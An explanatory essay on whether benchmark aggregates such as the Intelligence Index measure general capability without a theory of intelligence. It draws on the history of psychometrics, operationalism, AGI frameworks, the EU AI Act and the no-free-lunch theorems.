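# Can general capability be measured without deciding what intelligence is?

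## What is general capability, and what would it take to measure it?

General capability is how well a person or machine does across many kinds of task, whatever the reason for the success. Psychologists began trying to measure something like it in people in the early twentieth century, and companies and researchers now try to measure it in artificial intelligence (AI). Both set many varied tests, condense the results into one number and, very often, call that number intelligence. But there is no general agreement on what intelligence is, or on whether it is one thing. Anyone who relies on such a number therefore has reason to ask whether the measurement needs an account of intelligence to work, or whether it can record how widely a person or machine succeeds without one.

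### Two systems, one score

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first place on the Intelligence Index, a public ranking of language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Both scored 53 on version 4.3 of the index, which comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models.

The two models reached their scores in different ways. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 jobs that a model does by typing commands to a computer, Astra succeeded 59.1% of the time and Fable 52.0%. Fable did better on AA-Briefcase, which consists of long business projects, and on SciCode, which tests scientific programming. The index combines ten such evaluations using weights set by the company. Terminal-Bench counts for 10%, so Astra's lead of 7.1 percentage points there added about 0.7 of a point to its index score relative to Fable's, and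 Fable made up that difference on other evaluations.

On its methodology page Artificial Analysis presents the index as a synthesis of "overall language model intelligence". When it announced an earlier version in June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) named Claude Opus 4.8 "the most intelligent available model". Getting from test results to a phrase like that takes three separate claims:

- These models, run under these conditions, got these scores.
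- The weighted average is a fair summary of the scores.
- The average reveals a property, intelligence, which each model has in some amount and which caused it to score as it did.

People can accept the scores but reject the summary, for instance because they think coding should get half the weight instead of a fifth. They can also accept the summary but reject the claim that a single cause explains the scores. A decathlon total summarizes ten events well enough to rank athletes, and a spectator can use it without believing that one inner quantity determines performance in both the shot put and the 1,500 metres. The claims also require different evidence. Anyone can check the scores by running the tests again. Whether the summary is fair depends on what its users want to know. The causal claim requires evidence about how the systems work, or at least about how scores vary together across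 many systems.

Some vocabulary helps to keep these apart. A task is a piece of work together with some way of telling whether the system has done it. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with rules for running and marking them, and a score is the number that the marking yields. An aggregate combines several scores into one. In the simplest case, which is also the case of the Intelligence Index, it is a weighted average:

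A = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here each s is a score on one test, each w is the weight of that test, and the weights add up to one.

Even the scores in this formula depend on the company's decisions, and different decisions would have given a different index. AutomationBench-AA, another part of the index, has 657 tasks in simulated office software. Artificial Analysis gives partial credit for the objectives a model completes, but no credit on a task where the model breaks a guardrail. Astra scores 68.5% under that rule. If the company had counted only the tasks on which Astra met every objective and broke no guardrail, the same behaviour would have scored 41.6%. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, which is calculated by comparing competitors in pairs, as in chess, so the company has to convert it. In version 5.0.1 of the index, it subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000, so a model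 rated 1,000 enters the average at 25%.

### Thermometers and price indices

The causal claim involves a latent variable, a quantity that researchers don't observe directly but infer from the pattern of observed scores. Many accounts treat intelligence as a latent variable. Measurement theorists distinguish two ways scores can relate to what they are supposed to measure.

A measure is reflective when the property causes the scores. Temperature is the standard example. Put a mercury thermometer and an electrical one into the same bath of water and both readings rise, because the water is hot. In symbols, the simplest reflective model is

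sᵢ = λᵢθ + eᵢ

where θ is the property, λᵢ is how strongly instrument i responds to it, and eᵢ is everything else that affects the reading. Several things follow. Over many baths the two instruments should rise and fall together. If they do not, one of them is faulty or responds to something other than heat. And an engineer who throws one thermometer away loses some precision but still measures temperature.

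A measure is formative when its components define it. Statisticians who compile a consumer price index choose a basket of goods, weight each price by how much households spend on that good, and add up the results. If bread becomes more expensive while telephones become cheaper, neither price is an error. If the statisticians drop rent from the basket, they have a different index. Economists disagree about whether growth in the money supply pushes most prices up together, but statisticians can compile the index without settling that question.

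Artificial Analysis also publishes indexes that work like price indexes. Its indexes for single professions weight capabilities by how often each appears in the field's real tasks. The finance and accounting index, for example, gives 30% to multi-step knowledge work and 25% to business knowledge. An accountant can read the result as a forecast of how useful a model would be in a week's work, without assuming that the model has "financial intelligence" inside it. The Intelligence Index uses the same arithmetic, but the phrase "most intelligent" suggests that it measures a property of the model, as a thermometer measures temperature.

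The formula for A doesn't settle which interpretation is right. The average of ten thermometer readings is also a weighted average, and it is a good estimate of a real temperature. Someone who treats an index as reflective is making a claim about causes, which needs support from outside the calculation.

### From Spearman to Turing

The reflective reading goes back at least to 1904, when the English psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single general intelligence explained success at different mental tasks. His evidence was that people who did well at one task tended to do well at others. Critics soon offered other explanations for the same correlations. By the early 1920s, after the United States Army had tested its recruits on a large scale, magazines were publishing the debate.

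In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, the journalist Walter Lippmann (1922) warned readers of *The New Republic* that numerical results make it easy to mistake an intelligence test for something like a foot rule or a pair of scales. He pointed out that people have learned to isolate length and weight, whether in soldiers, bricks or molecules. A week later, in *The Reliability of Intelligence Tests*, he imagined a committee of sporting experts ordered to devise tests, each lasting an hour at most, to measure the true athletic capacity of all men for their whole careers. The committee could certainly produce a number, but he doubted that anybody had isolated the quality it was supposed to measure.

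In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote what became the best-known sentence of the debate: "Intelligence is what the tests test." He meant it as a starting point, though it sounds dismissive out of context. He called the definition narrow, wished that psychologists had chosen a more technical word than "intelligence", and asked readers to keep to it only until further observation allowed them to extend it.

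Boring then extended the definition within a page. Separate tests, such as those of arithmetic or verbal relations, correlate with one another less well than whole batteries of tests do. He explained this by supposing that each test draws partly on a common factor and partly on a special ability, and that the special abilities cancel out when the tester adds up the scores. He compared the common factor to power in physics, the amount of work done in a given time, and each special ability to a machine that uses the power. His definition had mentioned only tests, but he ended up with a quantity behind them, which is a reflective reading.

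The comparison matters for current AI models because their makers let users choose how long a model works on a problem. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, on a later version of the index Astra scores 43 at its lowest effort setting, taking 3.1 minutes per task, and 57 at its highest, taking 19.2 minutes. If intelligence is work per unit of time, fourteen extra points are poor evidence of more intelligence when they take about six times as long, but if it is the most a system can do with unlimited time, 57 is the score to quote. The scores don't show which of these conceptions is right.

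Four years after Boring's article, the physicist Percy Bridgman gave the idea behind its opening a general form. Bridgman worked at pressures so high that every existing gauge broke down, so he had to ask what "pressure" meant when no accepted instrument could measure it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), he concluded that a concept means nothing more than the set of operations people use to measure it, a view philosophers call operationalism. He applied this strictly enough to hold that measuring a field with a metre stick and measuring the distance to the moon by the travel time of light define, in principle, two concepts of length, because the operations are different. Scientists may use one name for both as long as the two procedures agree wherever both can be used, but he thought this agreement justified the shared name only on practical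 grounds.

His rule has real consequences when evaluators change their tests. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index and 50 on version 4.3. The natural explanation is that the company had made the tests harder. When the company introduced version 4.0, VentureBeat quoted a researcher, Aravind Sundar, as saying that people now measure intelligence less by recall and more by economically useful action. Both claims presuppose that the old and new tests measure the same thing, intelligence, in different ways. A strict operationalist must deny this and hold that the new tests define a new quantity with the same name.

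Few philosophers accept operationalism as a theory of meaning today, and Bridgman himself conceded in 1938 that his famous sentence went too far when taken out of context. The encyclopedia article gives two objections that bear on tests of capability. First, if a procedure defines a concept, the procedure is valid by definition and it makes no sense to ask whether it is valid, yet people do ask this about intelligence tests. Second, the philosopher Carl Hempel argued that having a separate concept for every procedure would fragment science endlessly and abandon the aim of a simple, unified account. Psychologists have still kept a good habit from operationalism, which is to say which observations will count, in a given experiment, as signs of what they are studying.

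Alan Turing's 1950 paper, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, is close to this tradition but not quite part of it. Turing thought the question "can machines think?" was too meaningless to discuss, so he replaced it with one on which evidence was possible, about how well a machine could play a game. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, one of them a machine, and tries to tell which is which. Unlike an operationalist, Turing left the meaning of "thinking" alone rather than defining it as success at the game. He allowed that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking, but do it so differently from a person that it plays badly.

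### Realism, operationalism and neutrality

This history leaves evaluators with three possible positions. Realism about intelligence is the view that intelligence is a real property of a system and causes its success on many tasks. A realist would take the tie between Astra and Fable as evidence that the two models are about equally intelligent, unless the tests are flawed. But ranking systems by intelligence also requires what *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) calls commensurability, the assumption that all forms of intelligence can be compared along one dimension or a few. A property can be real and have effects without being commensurable. Health is an example, since no obvious fact settles whether a person with asthma is healthier than a person with a bad back.

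Under operationalism, "intelligence according to version 4.3" is the score the test procedure produces. Both models score 53, so on this view they are tied by definition, and there is no further fact that the tests could have measured wrongly.

Neutrality is the policy of measuring general capability without asserting or denying realism. A neutral evaluator reports that both models scored 53 on this mixture of tasks and makes no claim about what produced the result. The statisticians who compile the price index likewise take no side in the argument over money supply. The psychologist Edward Tolman treated hunger the same way in his experiments on rats. He recorded it as the time since the last feeding because he needed something he could control, but he never denied that hunger was also a feeling.

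Neutrality can easily slide into denying realism, as it does in *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025), the fullest recent defence of a neutral approach. The paper argues that evaluators should measure how broadly and reliably a model performs and stop appealing to intelligence. To the objection that intelligence is real, it replies that intelligence "may exist" but that mentioning it brings an evaluation no practical gain. That reply is neutral, but the abstract says that intelligence "is not what enables generality". This is a causal claim, and it needs evidence as much as the realist's does. A measure that works without reference to a cause gives no evidence that the cause is absent. Thermometers were useful long before physicists knew what heat was, and their usefulness did not count against any theory of heat.

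Operationalism is not neutral either, since it holds that there is nothing more to intelligence than the procedure for measuring it, which a realist cannot accept. A realist and someone who thinks intelligence is a myth can both accept a neutral measure without giving up their views. This is the main attraction of neutrality, provided that an evaluator can choose tests, weights and marking rules without relying on a view of what intelligence is.

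### What rests on the number

Claims about progress are the most obvious case. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reproduced an early assessment in which Astra performed about as well on the Intelligence Index as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. By 9 September, under version 4.3 of the index, Artificial Analysis (2026) had Astra six points ahead. A change of scale cannot explain this, since two bodies at the same temperature in Celsius are also at the same temperature in Fahrenheit. Whether Astra was a clear advance depended on the mixture of tests. A realist has to decide which mixture came closer to the truth, but on a formative reading both results can stand as answers to different questions.

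Astra cost $3.26 per index task and Fable $7.63. If their shared score of 53 measured one underlying property, a firm choosing between them would have some reason to expect equal performance on untested work, and so to take the cheaper model. If 53 only combines results from a particular set of tests, the models are tied only on that set as a whole. A firm whose work resembles Terminal-Bench should then prefer Astra even at equal prices, while a firm with long projects like those in AA-Briefcase might find Fable worth the extra money.

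Discussions of artificial general intelligence conflate the two readings. Dhar and his co-authors describe the term as referring to systems that may eventually reach parity with human intelligence across a wide range of abilities. Evaluators can test the range of abilities task by task. But parity of intelligence is a claim about the systems themselves, and even perfect test results would not establish it without an argument that the same property produced success in both the people and the machines. Lawmakers have sometimes relied on the range of abilities alone. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which it defines by their generality and their competence at a wide range of distinct tasks. A regulator applying that definition needs a defensible measure of breadth, but not a theory of intelligence.

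## Why might breadth of success be enough?

Dhar and colleagues argue that an evaluation must take breadth, which they call generality, into account but can drop every other assumption about intelligence. Part of their argument is sound, but less of it than they claim.

### Three assumptions and their formulas

They start from two older ways of talking about intelligent machines. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, wanted methods that did not depend on any narrow problem domain. In that spirit, people call a system intelligent because it reaches many different goals. Others say that the system reaches many goals because it possesses something, intelligence, that enables it to. From this contrast Dhar and colleagues draw three assumptions that they find at work in tests of machine intelligence:

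- Generality: developers should build systems that can do many kinds of task.
- Stability: a fixed set of tasks stands for intelligence, and a system should solve those.
- Realism: researchers should aim at intelligence itself, the property behind the successes.

Each assumption gets a formula. Take a population of tasks, and let Q give every task t a weight, with the weights adding up to one. Let f(M, t) be the success of model M on task t, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a finite list of tasks the formulas come to this:

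Generality: E_G(M) = Σ Q(t) · f(M, t)

Stability: E_S(M) = F( f(M, t) for every t in S )

Realism: E_R(M) = Σ Q(t) · gₜ( I(M) )

Generality is expected performance, meaning M's average score on tasks drawn at random according to Q. It is the same kind of weighted average as the Intelligence Index. In the stability formula, S is a fixed benchmark, and F is any rule for combining the scores, such as their mean or minimum. In the realism formula, I(M) is a latent vector, a list of k unobserved numbers describing the model, and gₜ is a decoder, a function that turns this list into a score on task t.

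Dhar and colleagues reason that if intelligence is a fixed property, the capacities it unlocks are fixed too, so testers who can list those capacities can build a representative set of tasks around them. This inference from realism to stable tests is doubtful. Engineers who believe that temperature is real have moved from mercury to platinum wire and infrared sensors, and that belief lets them say all the instruments measure the same thing. An evaluator who treats a score as an index, like a price index, has more reason to worry when the tests change, because new components make a new index.

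### Three engineers and three sports

To show that generality needs no further assumptions, the paper describes three engineers who each design a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. One optimizes average performance across all three, and her robot learns a representation that transfers flexibly among them. Another assumes he knows the relevant tasks in advance and fixes the set at handball and badminton, so his robot excels at those and fails at polo. The third postulates an "athletic intelligence", a vector from which a decoder for each sport derives the robot's performance. He fails because, according to the paper, no finite vector can capture the incompatible gradients of the three tasks. (A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the design would alter performance fastest.) Dhar and colleagues conclude that engineers can pursue broad capability without a fixed task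 set or a latent variable.

The conclusion is right, but the story does little to establish it. Only the generality engineer gets to work on polo, which is enough to explain why the stability engineer's robot can't play it. If he had all three sports and F were the plain average, his formula would be the same as hers with equal weights. Her formula also gives no assurance that her robot would succeed at tennis, which Q leaves out. In practice she too has to pick a finite sample of tasks for each test, as Dhar and colleagues accept when they ask for a diverse and representative one. The difference between the two engineers is that she is willing to change the sample later.

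The claim that the realism engineer fails is a mathematical one, and it is false. Suppose that a robot scores 0.8 at handball, 0.6 at badminton and 0.3 at polo. Let I(M) be the list (0.8, 0.6, 0.3), and let each decoder read off the entry for its own sport. This three-entry vector reproduces the robot's performance exactly. It would do so even if conflicting gradients meant that the robot could improve at polo only by getting worse at badminton. That conflict would limit the scores of any robot that has to play both, including the generality engineer's, but the scores could still be written as a list.

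The notation is also a problem, because the paper evaluates each sport's gradient at a point marked with a star, which usually denotes an optimum. The gradient is zero at the optimum of a smooth problem without constraints, so all three gradients would be zero and therefore compatible.

### What the realism formula leaves open

The trick with the list works for any finite set of tasks and any record of performance. A robot that excelled at polo and failed at everything else would fit the formula, and so would one with random scores.

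Requiring a shorter vector does not help by itself. The robot's three scores can be written as a single number, 0.806030, if the handball decoder reads the first two decimal places, the badminton decoder the next two and the polo decoder the last two. Requiring the formula to hold on an endless supply of tasks does not help either, at least for neural networks. A network consists of a finite list of numbers, its parameters, and a recipe for computing with them. If I(M) is the parameters, and each decoder runs the network on its task and records the success rate, the formula holds for all networks with the same recipe on every task that anyone could set, yet nobody would say this proves that intelligence is real.

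So no test could contradict the realist's formula as it stands. It becomes testable when someone restricts both the vector and the decoders. A strict version would reduce the vector to a single number and require every decoder's output to rise with it. Under that rule, a model that beats another on one task cannot do worse on any other. GPT-6 Astra did better on Terminal-Bench and Claude Fable 5.1 did better on SciCode, which breaks the rule unless one of the differences came from luck in the runs. Spearman's followers defended a looser version, in which each test also draws on an ability specific to that test. To check a looser version, researchers need the pattern of scores across many systems, not just one robot or one pair of models.

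If the realism formula holds, f(M, t) equals gₜ(I(M)) for every task, so it gives the same number as the generality formula. For the robot above, with equal weights, both give about 0.57. Two engineers who each maximized one of these quantities would always prefer the same robot, so the formulas cannot explain why one engineer succeeds in the story and the other fails. Realists and their opponents can agree on the score and still disagree about what explains it.

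This supports neutrality better than the thought experiment does. An evaluator can compute the average from the tasks, weights and scores without knowing I(M) or having an opinion about it.

But the three researchers have elsewhere treated averaging as a sign of realism. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, which they published in the same month, includes a rubric for detecting what researchers assume about intelligence. The rubric lists aggregating across domains as a realist indicator and gives BIG-bench, a large collection of varied language tasks, as an example. Pluralists, who hold that there are many kinds of intelligence with no common scale, refuse to aggregate. The same paper classes as realist a formula by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which computes a weighted sum of an agent's success in many environments. This formula differs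 from the generality formula only in using environments instead of tasks and in what it calls the result. Yet in their argument for generality, Dhar and colleagues cite BIG-bench as an example of the generality assumption.

The rubric seems to conflate what to reward with what produced the scores. Anyone who adds scores must accept that a point on one task can make up for a point on another but, as with the decathlon total, this is only a view about what to reward. A strict pluralist may still object that no exchange rate between two tasks makes sense, and so reject even the neutral average.

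### When an average is not enough

Dhar and colleagues define generality as a mean, but then argue that a mean is not enough. Two systems can have the same average even if one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. A score based only on the mean is the same for both, so it cannot predict how they will compare when the mix of difficulties changes. Dhar and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to look at how success declines as tasks get harder. They measure generality as the reciprocal of a spread, following work that José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues published in 2021.

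Dhar and colleagues object to the concept of intelligence partly because nobody has a stable definition of it. That criticism is fair, but it also applies, to a lesser degree, to "generality", the concept they propose instead. Over the course of the paper, they use "generality" to mean an average, the reciprocal of a spread, and "the breadth and consistency of performance across tasks".

The point about difficulty shows that an evaluator who cares about many tasks should report more than an average. It does not establish their further claim that generality is necessary, in the sense that no coherent evaluation can do without it. Someone who wants to know whether a program predicts the shapes of proteins can test exactly that, and the result will be coherent without any measure of breadth.

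### The evidence from benchmarks

The empirical side of the case concerns tests that aim at intelligence directly, mainly ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Dhar and colleagues plot language models' scores on two editions of ARC-AGI against their results on LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Another plot covers three practical benchmarks, which test models on science questions (OpenBookQA), picking out names and similar items from a text (Entity Extraction) and programming questions (StackUnseen). Dhar and colleagues conclude from the plots that strong performance on intelligence benchmarks has "limited correlation" with human preference or task performance.

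Neither the text nor the appendix gives a correlation coefficient, and "limited" could describe almost any value below one. The paper explains the finding by saying that a model with a higher ARC score is not necessarily better on LMArena. That would be true even if five models ranked the same on both benchmarks except that the top two changed places, which gives a rank correlation of 0.9. Readers would need the coefficient, the number of models and some measure of uncertainty to know whether the relationship is weak. The abstract also claims that intelligence does not predict performance on summarization, but none of the three practical benchmarks tests summarization.

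If the correlations are low, that would be a good reason not to treat ARC-AGI as a measure of general capability, and a useful warning to anyone choosing a model. But a realist could easily accept this. She might say that LMArena voters reward tone and layout as well as competence, or that ARC-AGI is a poor test of intelligence. A test's failure is evidence against the property it was meant to measure only if there was good reason to expect the test to work.

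### Three objections

Dhar and colleagues expect some readers to say that the field already works this way, since developers train models on many tasks at once. They answer that evaluation has not caught up with training, because people still judge a model's capability by benchmarks that each contain a single type of task, and evaluators rarely specify a task distribution or an error bound. This answer is partly out of date, since the Intelligence Index averages ten varied evaluations under stated weights, which comes close to what they ask for. But its makers chose those ten evaluations rather than sampling them at random from a population defined beforehand.

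Another objection is that nobody needs generality if a specialized system does the job. Dhar and colleagues reply that narrow systems are often brittle and hard to maintain across different settings, and that a system must be broad to stay robust as tasks change over time. They may well be right about offices where the work changes every month. But their reply is advice about which systems to build or buy, and a firm with one stable task can reasonably ignore it.

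The last objection, that intelligence is real, matters most for neutrality. It rests on the correlations between tasks, which Spearman explained by a single general intelligence. Dhar and colleagues suggest that general behaviour could instead arise because tasks overlap in what they require, and because learning problems share inductive biases, the built-in leanings that make a learner prefer some solutions to others. They then appeal to Occam's razor, the rule against assuming more than an explanation requires. If overlap and shared biases account for the correlations, there is no need to assume intelligence as well.

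The word "if" matters here because the paper offers its alternative as a possibility and does not test it. The alternative may also conflict less with realism than it seems to. An inductive bias that helps one learner with many problems is a property of that learner, and it causes success on many tasks. Some realists would be content to call that intelligence. In any case, a neutral evaluator does not need the razor, because it is a rule for choosing between explanations and she is not choosing one.

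The practical half of the reply, that evaluators gain nothing by mentioning intelligence, is less secure than it sounds, because latent variables are useful even to people who want to leave mechanisms out. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) set out to describe what a system can accomplish while staying agnostic about how it does so. They note that simple aggregation would be enough to combine scores, but that item-response theory could be more robust and informative. Item-response theory is a family of statistical models that infer a test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Ability in these models is a latent variable. An evaluator can use it as a statistical convenience without making any claim about causes, but the models account for differences in question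 difficulty, which a plain average ignores.

### Capabilities, not processes

Well before 2025, other researchers had defined general AI by what it can do. The best-known attempt is *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper usually called "Levels of AGI". It reviews nine definitions of artificial general intelligence and draws six principles from them, beginning with "Focus on Capabilities, not Processes". Morris and colleagues agree with Turing that whether a machine can think is a separate question from what it can do. They consider what it can do easier to measure and more important for judging its impact. On their account, a general system need not be conscious or understand things as people do. They allow in a footnote that research into the inner workings of networks may one day make it practical to measure processes, and that future definitions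 might use such measures. Their approach is more neutral than the 2025 paper's because they set the question of mechanism aside without claiming to have answered it.

Their framework rates systems on two dimensions. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level of performance. A "Competent AGI" does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. An "Expert AGI" reaches the 90th percentile, an "Exceptional AGI" reaches the 99th, and a superhuman system outperforms everyone. The paper placed ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2 one step below Competent as of September 2023. Such models could write short essays and simple code competently, but on most tasks they did only as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better.

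Counting the tasks on which a system scores above a bar is different from averaging its scores. A system that scores 0.6 on each of ten tasks has the same average as one that scores 1 on six of them and 0 on the other four. With the bar at 0.5, the first system passes all ten tasks and the second passes six, but with the bar at 0.9, the first passes none and the second still passes six. Counting this way doesn't require a theory of intelligence, though somebody has to set the bar.

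Morris and colleagues do not settle which tasks belong on the list or what share of them a system must master, and they ask whether some tasks, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory. They want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks, since nobody can list everything a general system might do. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an assessment of competing definitions of AGI, points out that there is no established procedure for changing the levels or the choice of benchmarks over time, and that benchmark selection remains linked to the laboratory that wrote the framework.

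The framework also divides breadth into two classes, narrow and general. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) proposes finer grades for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. To reach one of these grades, an agent must succeed across domains that involve different cognitive capabilities, such as linguistic, logical and creative ones. The requirement is sensible, but applying it takes some idea of which capabilities a task involves, and to that extent the measurement depends on psychology again.

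It comes back more openly in the framework of Burnell and colleagues, some of whom also worked on "Levels of AGI". They divide general intelligence into ten faculties drawn from research on human cognition. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. A system takes tests of each faculty, and so does a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The resulting profile shows the percentage of people the system outperforms in each faculty.

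A profile has an advantage over a single number because it avoids the question of how to weigh memory against reasoning. But it still depends on a view of how minds are organized. The researchers want tasks that isolate each faculty, and a tester can't isolate attention from memory without some account of what each contributes to a performance. They also hypothesize that a system with a marked weakness in any of the ten faculties will be unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can do, which is a causal claim that experiments could check. They acknowledge that parts of human cognition may be irrelevant to machines and that machines may have processes of their own. So they are agnostic about how a system implements a faculty, but not about whether these ten faculties are the right way to divide up its abilities.

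### Breadth as something to explain

Some people who think about advanced AI have long taken breadth of success as the starting point and then asked what produces it. Beavers build dams and bees build hives by instinct. Humans can learn to build both, along with much else that evolution never prepared them for. Chimpanzees are close relatives of humans, with brains about a third the size, but they learn far less. On this view, "general intelligence" is a name for whatever causes the difference. The variety of human achievement is what needs explaining, and any definition that specifies an algorithm or a brain structure is already a theory about its cause.

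Like the 2025 paper, this view keeps theories out of the definition, but its purpose is different. Dhar and colleagues hold that an evaluation needs only a record of broad success. This view treats that record as evidence of some set of capacities that many tasks share, and the interesting work is to find out what they are. It isn't neutral, since it presumes that such shared capacities explain the success, but it leaves open how many there are and doesn't require a single quantity that ranks people or machines. It also separates breadth from human-level skill. A machine might learn an enormous variety of things and do each of them worse than an unskilled person. "Levels of AGI" has no category for such a machine, because even its lowest level of general AI requires performance equal to an unskilled person's.

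*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) argues that definitions by performance are "inherently empty of the architectural qualities that define genuine intelligence", and therefore give researchers no direction about what to build. The point about direction is fair, but a measure can be useful without guiding design. Drivers use fuel economy figures, even though an engineer couldn't design an engine from them. However, the claim that architecture defines genuine intelligence assumes the kind of theory that neutral evaluators are trying to do without.

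### Definitions in a charter and a law

Companies and lawmakers have also defined general AI by breadth, for their own purposes. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues credit this definition for not specifying how a system must work and for suggesting a way to measure AGI. But they note that some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear economic value, and that a system might be capable of valuable work that it never does because the law or public opinion keeps it out of use.

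The charter's wording also leaves unclear what to count. "Most" could refer to the number of occupations, the hours people work or the wages they earn, and a system could pass by one of these measures and fail by another. The charter's first condition, autonomy, has little to do with breadth. A system might do every kind of office work very well and still need a person to start each job. "Levels of AGI" therefore puts autonomy on a separate scale, as a matter of how people choose to use a system.

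The European Union's AI Act needs a definition that officials can apply. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, however it reaches the market. According to *Recital 97*, part of the explanatory text that precedes the articles, the definition should be based on the model's key functional characteristics. This is close to the DeepMind principle of capabilities over processes. But if generality just means being able to perform many tasks, the second condition in the definition adds little beyond requiring competence.

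To identify such models, the law and its official guidance use measures that are easier to count. Under Recital 98 of the act, which the European Commission quotes in its questions and answers, models with at least a billion parameters should count as significantly general if they were trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision. (In self-supervised training, a model learns from raw material without human labels, for instance by predicting the next word.) The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) use the amount of computation in training instead. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the indicative criterion is that training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic, and that the model can generate language or turn text into images or video.

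Neither a parameter count nor a computing budget measures breadth. Both describe how developers made a model, and they indicate what it can do only because large models trained on varied data have generally turned out to be versatile. The European Commission accepts that a model above the threshold may exceptionally fall outside the definition if it lacks significant generality, and that one below it may fall within the definition if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks. To decide such a case, an official would have to say which tasks are distinct and how many make a wide range.

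## Can tasks and their weights be chosen neutrally?

An official who has drawn up a list of distinct tasks still has to decide how much each one counts. Suppose that system A scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 on three tasks, while system B scores 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8. With equal weights A leads, 0.70 to 0.67. Now give the third task a share w of the total weight, and divide the rest between the other two in any way. The averages become

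A: 0.9 − 0.6w

B: 0.6 + 0.2w

They are equal when the third task's weight, w, is 0.375. B leads when w is higher, but the scores don't determine what w is.

Equal weights are not neutral, because their effect depends on how the evaluator divides work into tasks. Suppose the third task is translation, and the evaluator splits it into translation from French and translation from Spanish. If both systems do as well in each language as they did on the original task, equal weights over the four tasks give A 0.60 and B 0.70. Splitting the task has moved B ahead of A.

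### Averaging over all possible problems

The no-free-lunch theorems show why an evaluator cannot avoid choosing tasks and weights by counting every possible task. David Wolpert published the first of them in the 1990s, for machines that learn from examples, and in 1997 he and William Macready added theorems for search.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain the idea with an example about oatmeal. Someone gets a bowl every morning and predicts, from the earlier bowls, whether it will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible methods of prediction. Every method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. This is because each of the eight possible patterns of results, such as right, wrong, right, occurs in exactly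 one history for a given method, since a guess and its result together reveal whether the bowl was tasty. If all histories count equally, every method is wrong half the time on average, including one that always expects the opposite of what it has seen.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, gives the general result for search. A search algorithm looks for good values of an unknown function f by trying one new point after another. For any two algorithms a and b, any number of trials m, and any measure of performance Φ that depends on the values found,

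Σ E(Φ | f, m, a) = Σ E(Φ | f, m, b)

where E is the expected value and the sum runs over every function from the set of points to the set of possible values. The theorem for learning concerns errors on cases outside the training data, and it holds for some ways of counting errors, including a simple tally of wrong answers.

One strange consequence involves cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learning methods by testing each on data held back from training and keeping the best. Wolpert imagines a scientist who keeps the worst instead. Averaged over all possible problems, this scientist does as well as one who keeps the best.

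These theorems are about methods of learning and search, but a similar result holds for finished systems. For every task that rewards the answer 4 to the question "what is 2 + 2?", the set of all possible tasks contains others that reward 5 or 17. If all these tasks count equally, a calculator scores no better on average than a machine that prints random digits. A ranking therefore needs weights that favour some tasks over others.

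Unequal weights are not sufficient either, because Wolpert proves that algorithms also tie when their performance is averaged over all possible ways of weighting the problems. An algorithm that does well under some weightings must do correspondingly badly under the rest. Igel and Toussaint explain in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* when equally weighted problems produce a tie. All algorithms perform equally on average over a finite set of functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling any function's values among the points gives another function in the set. A set of smooth landscapes fails this condition, since shuffling the heights of a gentle hill makes it jagged. They conclude that the classes of problems people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy it.

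If all eight oatmeal histories are equally likely, as the uniform average assumes, two tasty bowls leave the odds for the third exactly even. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call the assumption of equal likelihood unmotivated and point out that it amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Wolpert does not recommend the uniform average either. He uses it to prove results about unequal weights and to compare algorithms without assuming any particular weights. On his account, how well an algorithm fits the problems it meets determines its performance. His formula for performance, which holds for any distribution of problems, multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. One list describes the algorithm and the other gives the probability of each problem. The generality formula of Dhar and colleagues has the same form, with Q as the second list.

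### What real problems have in common

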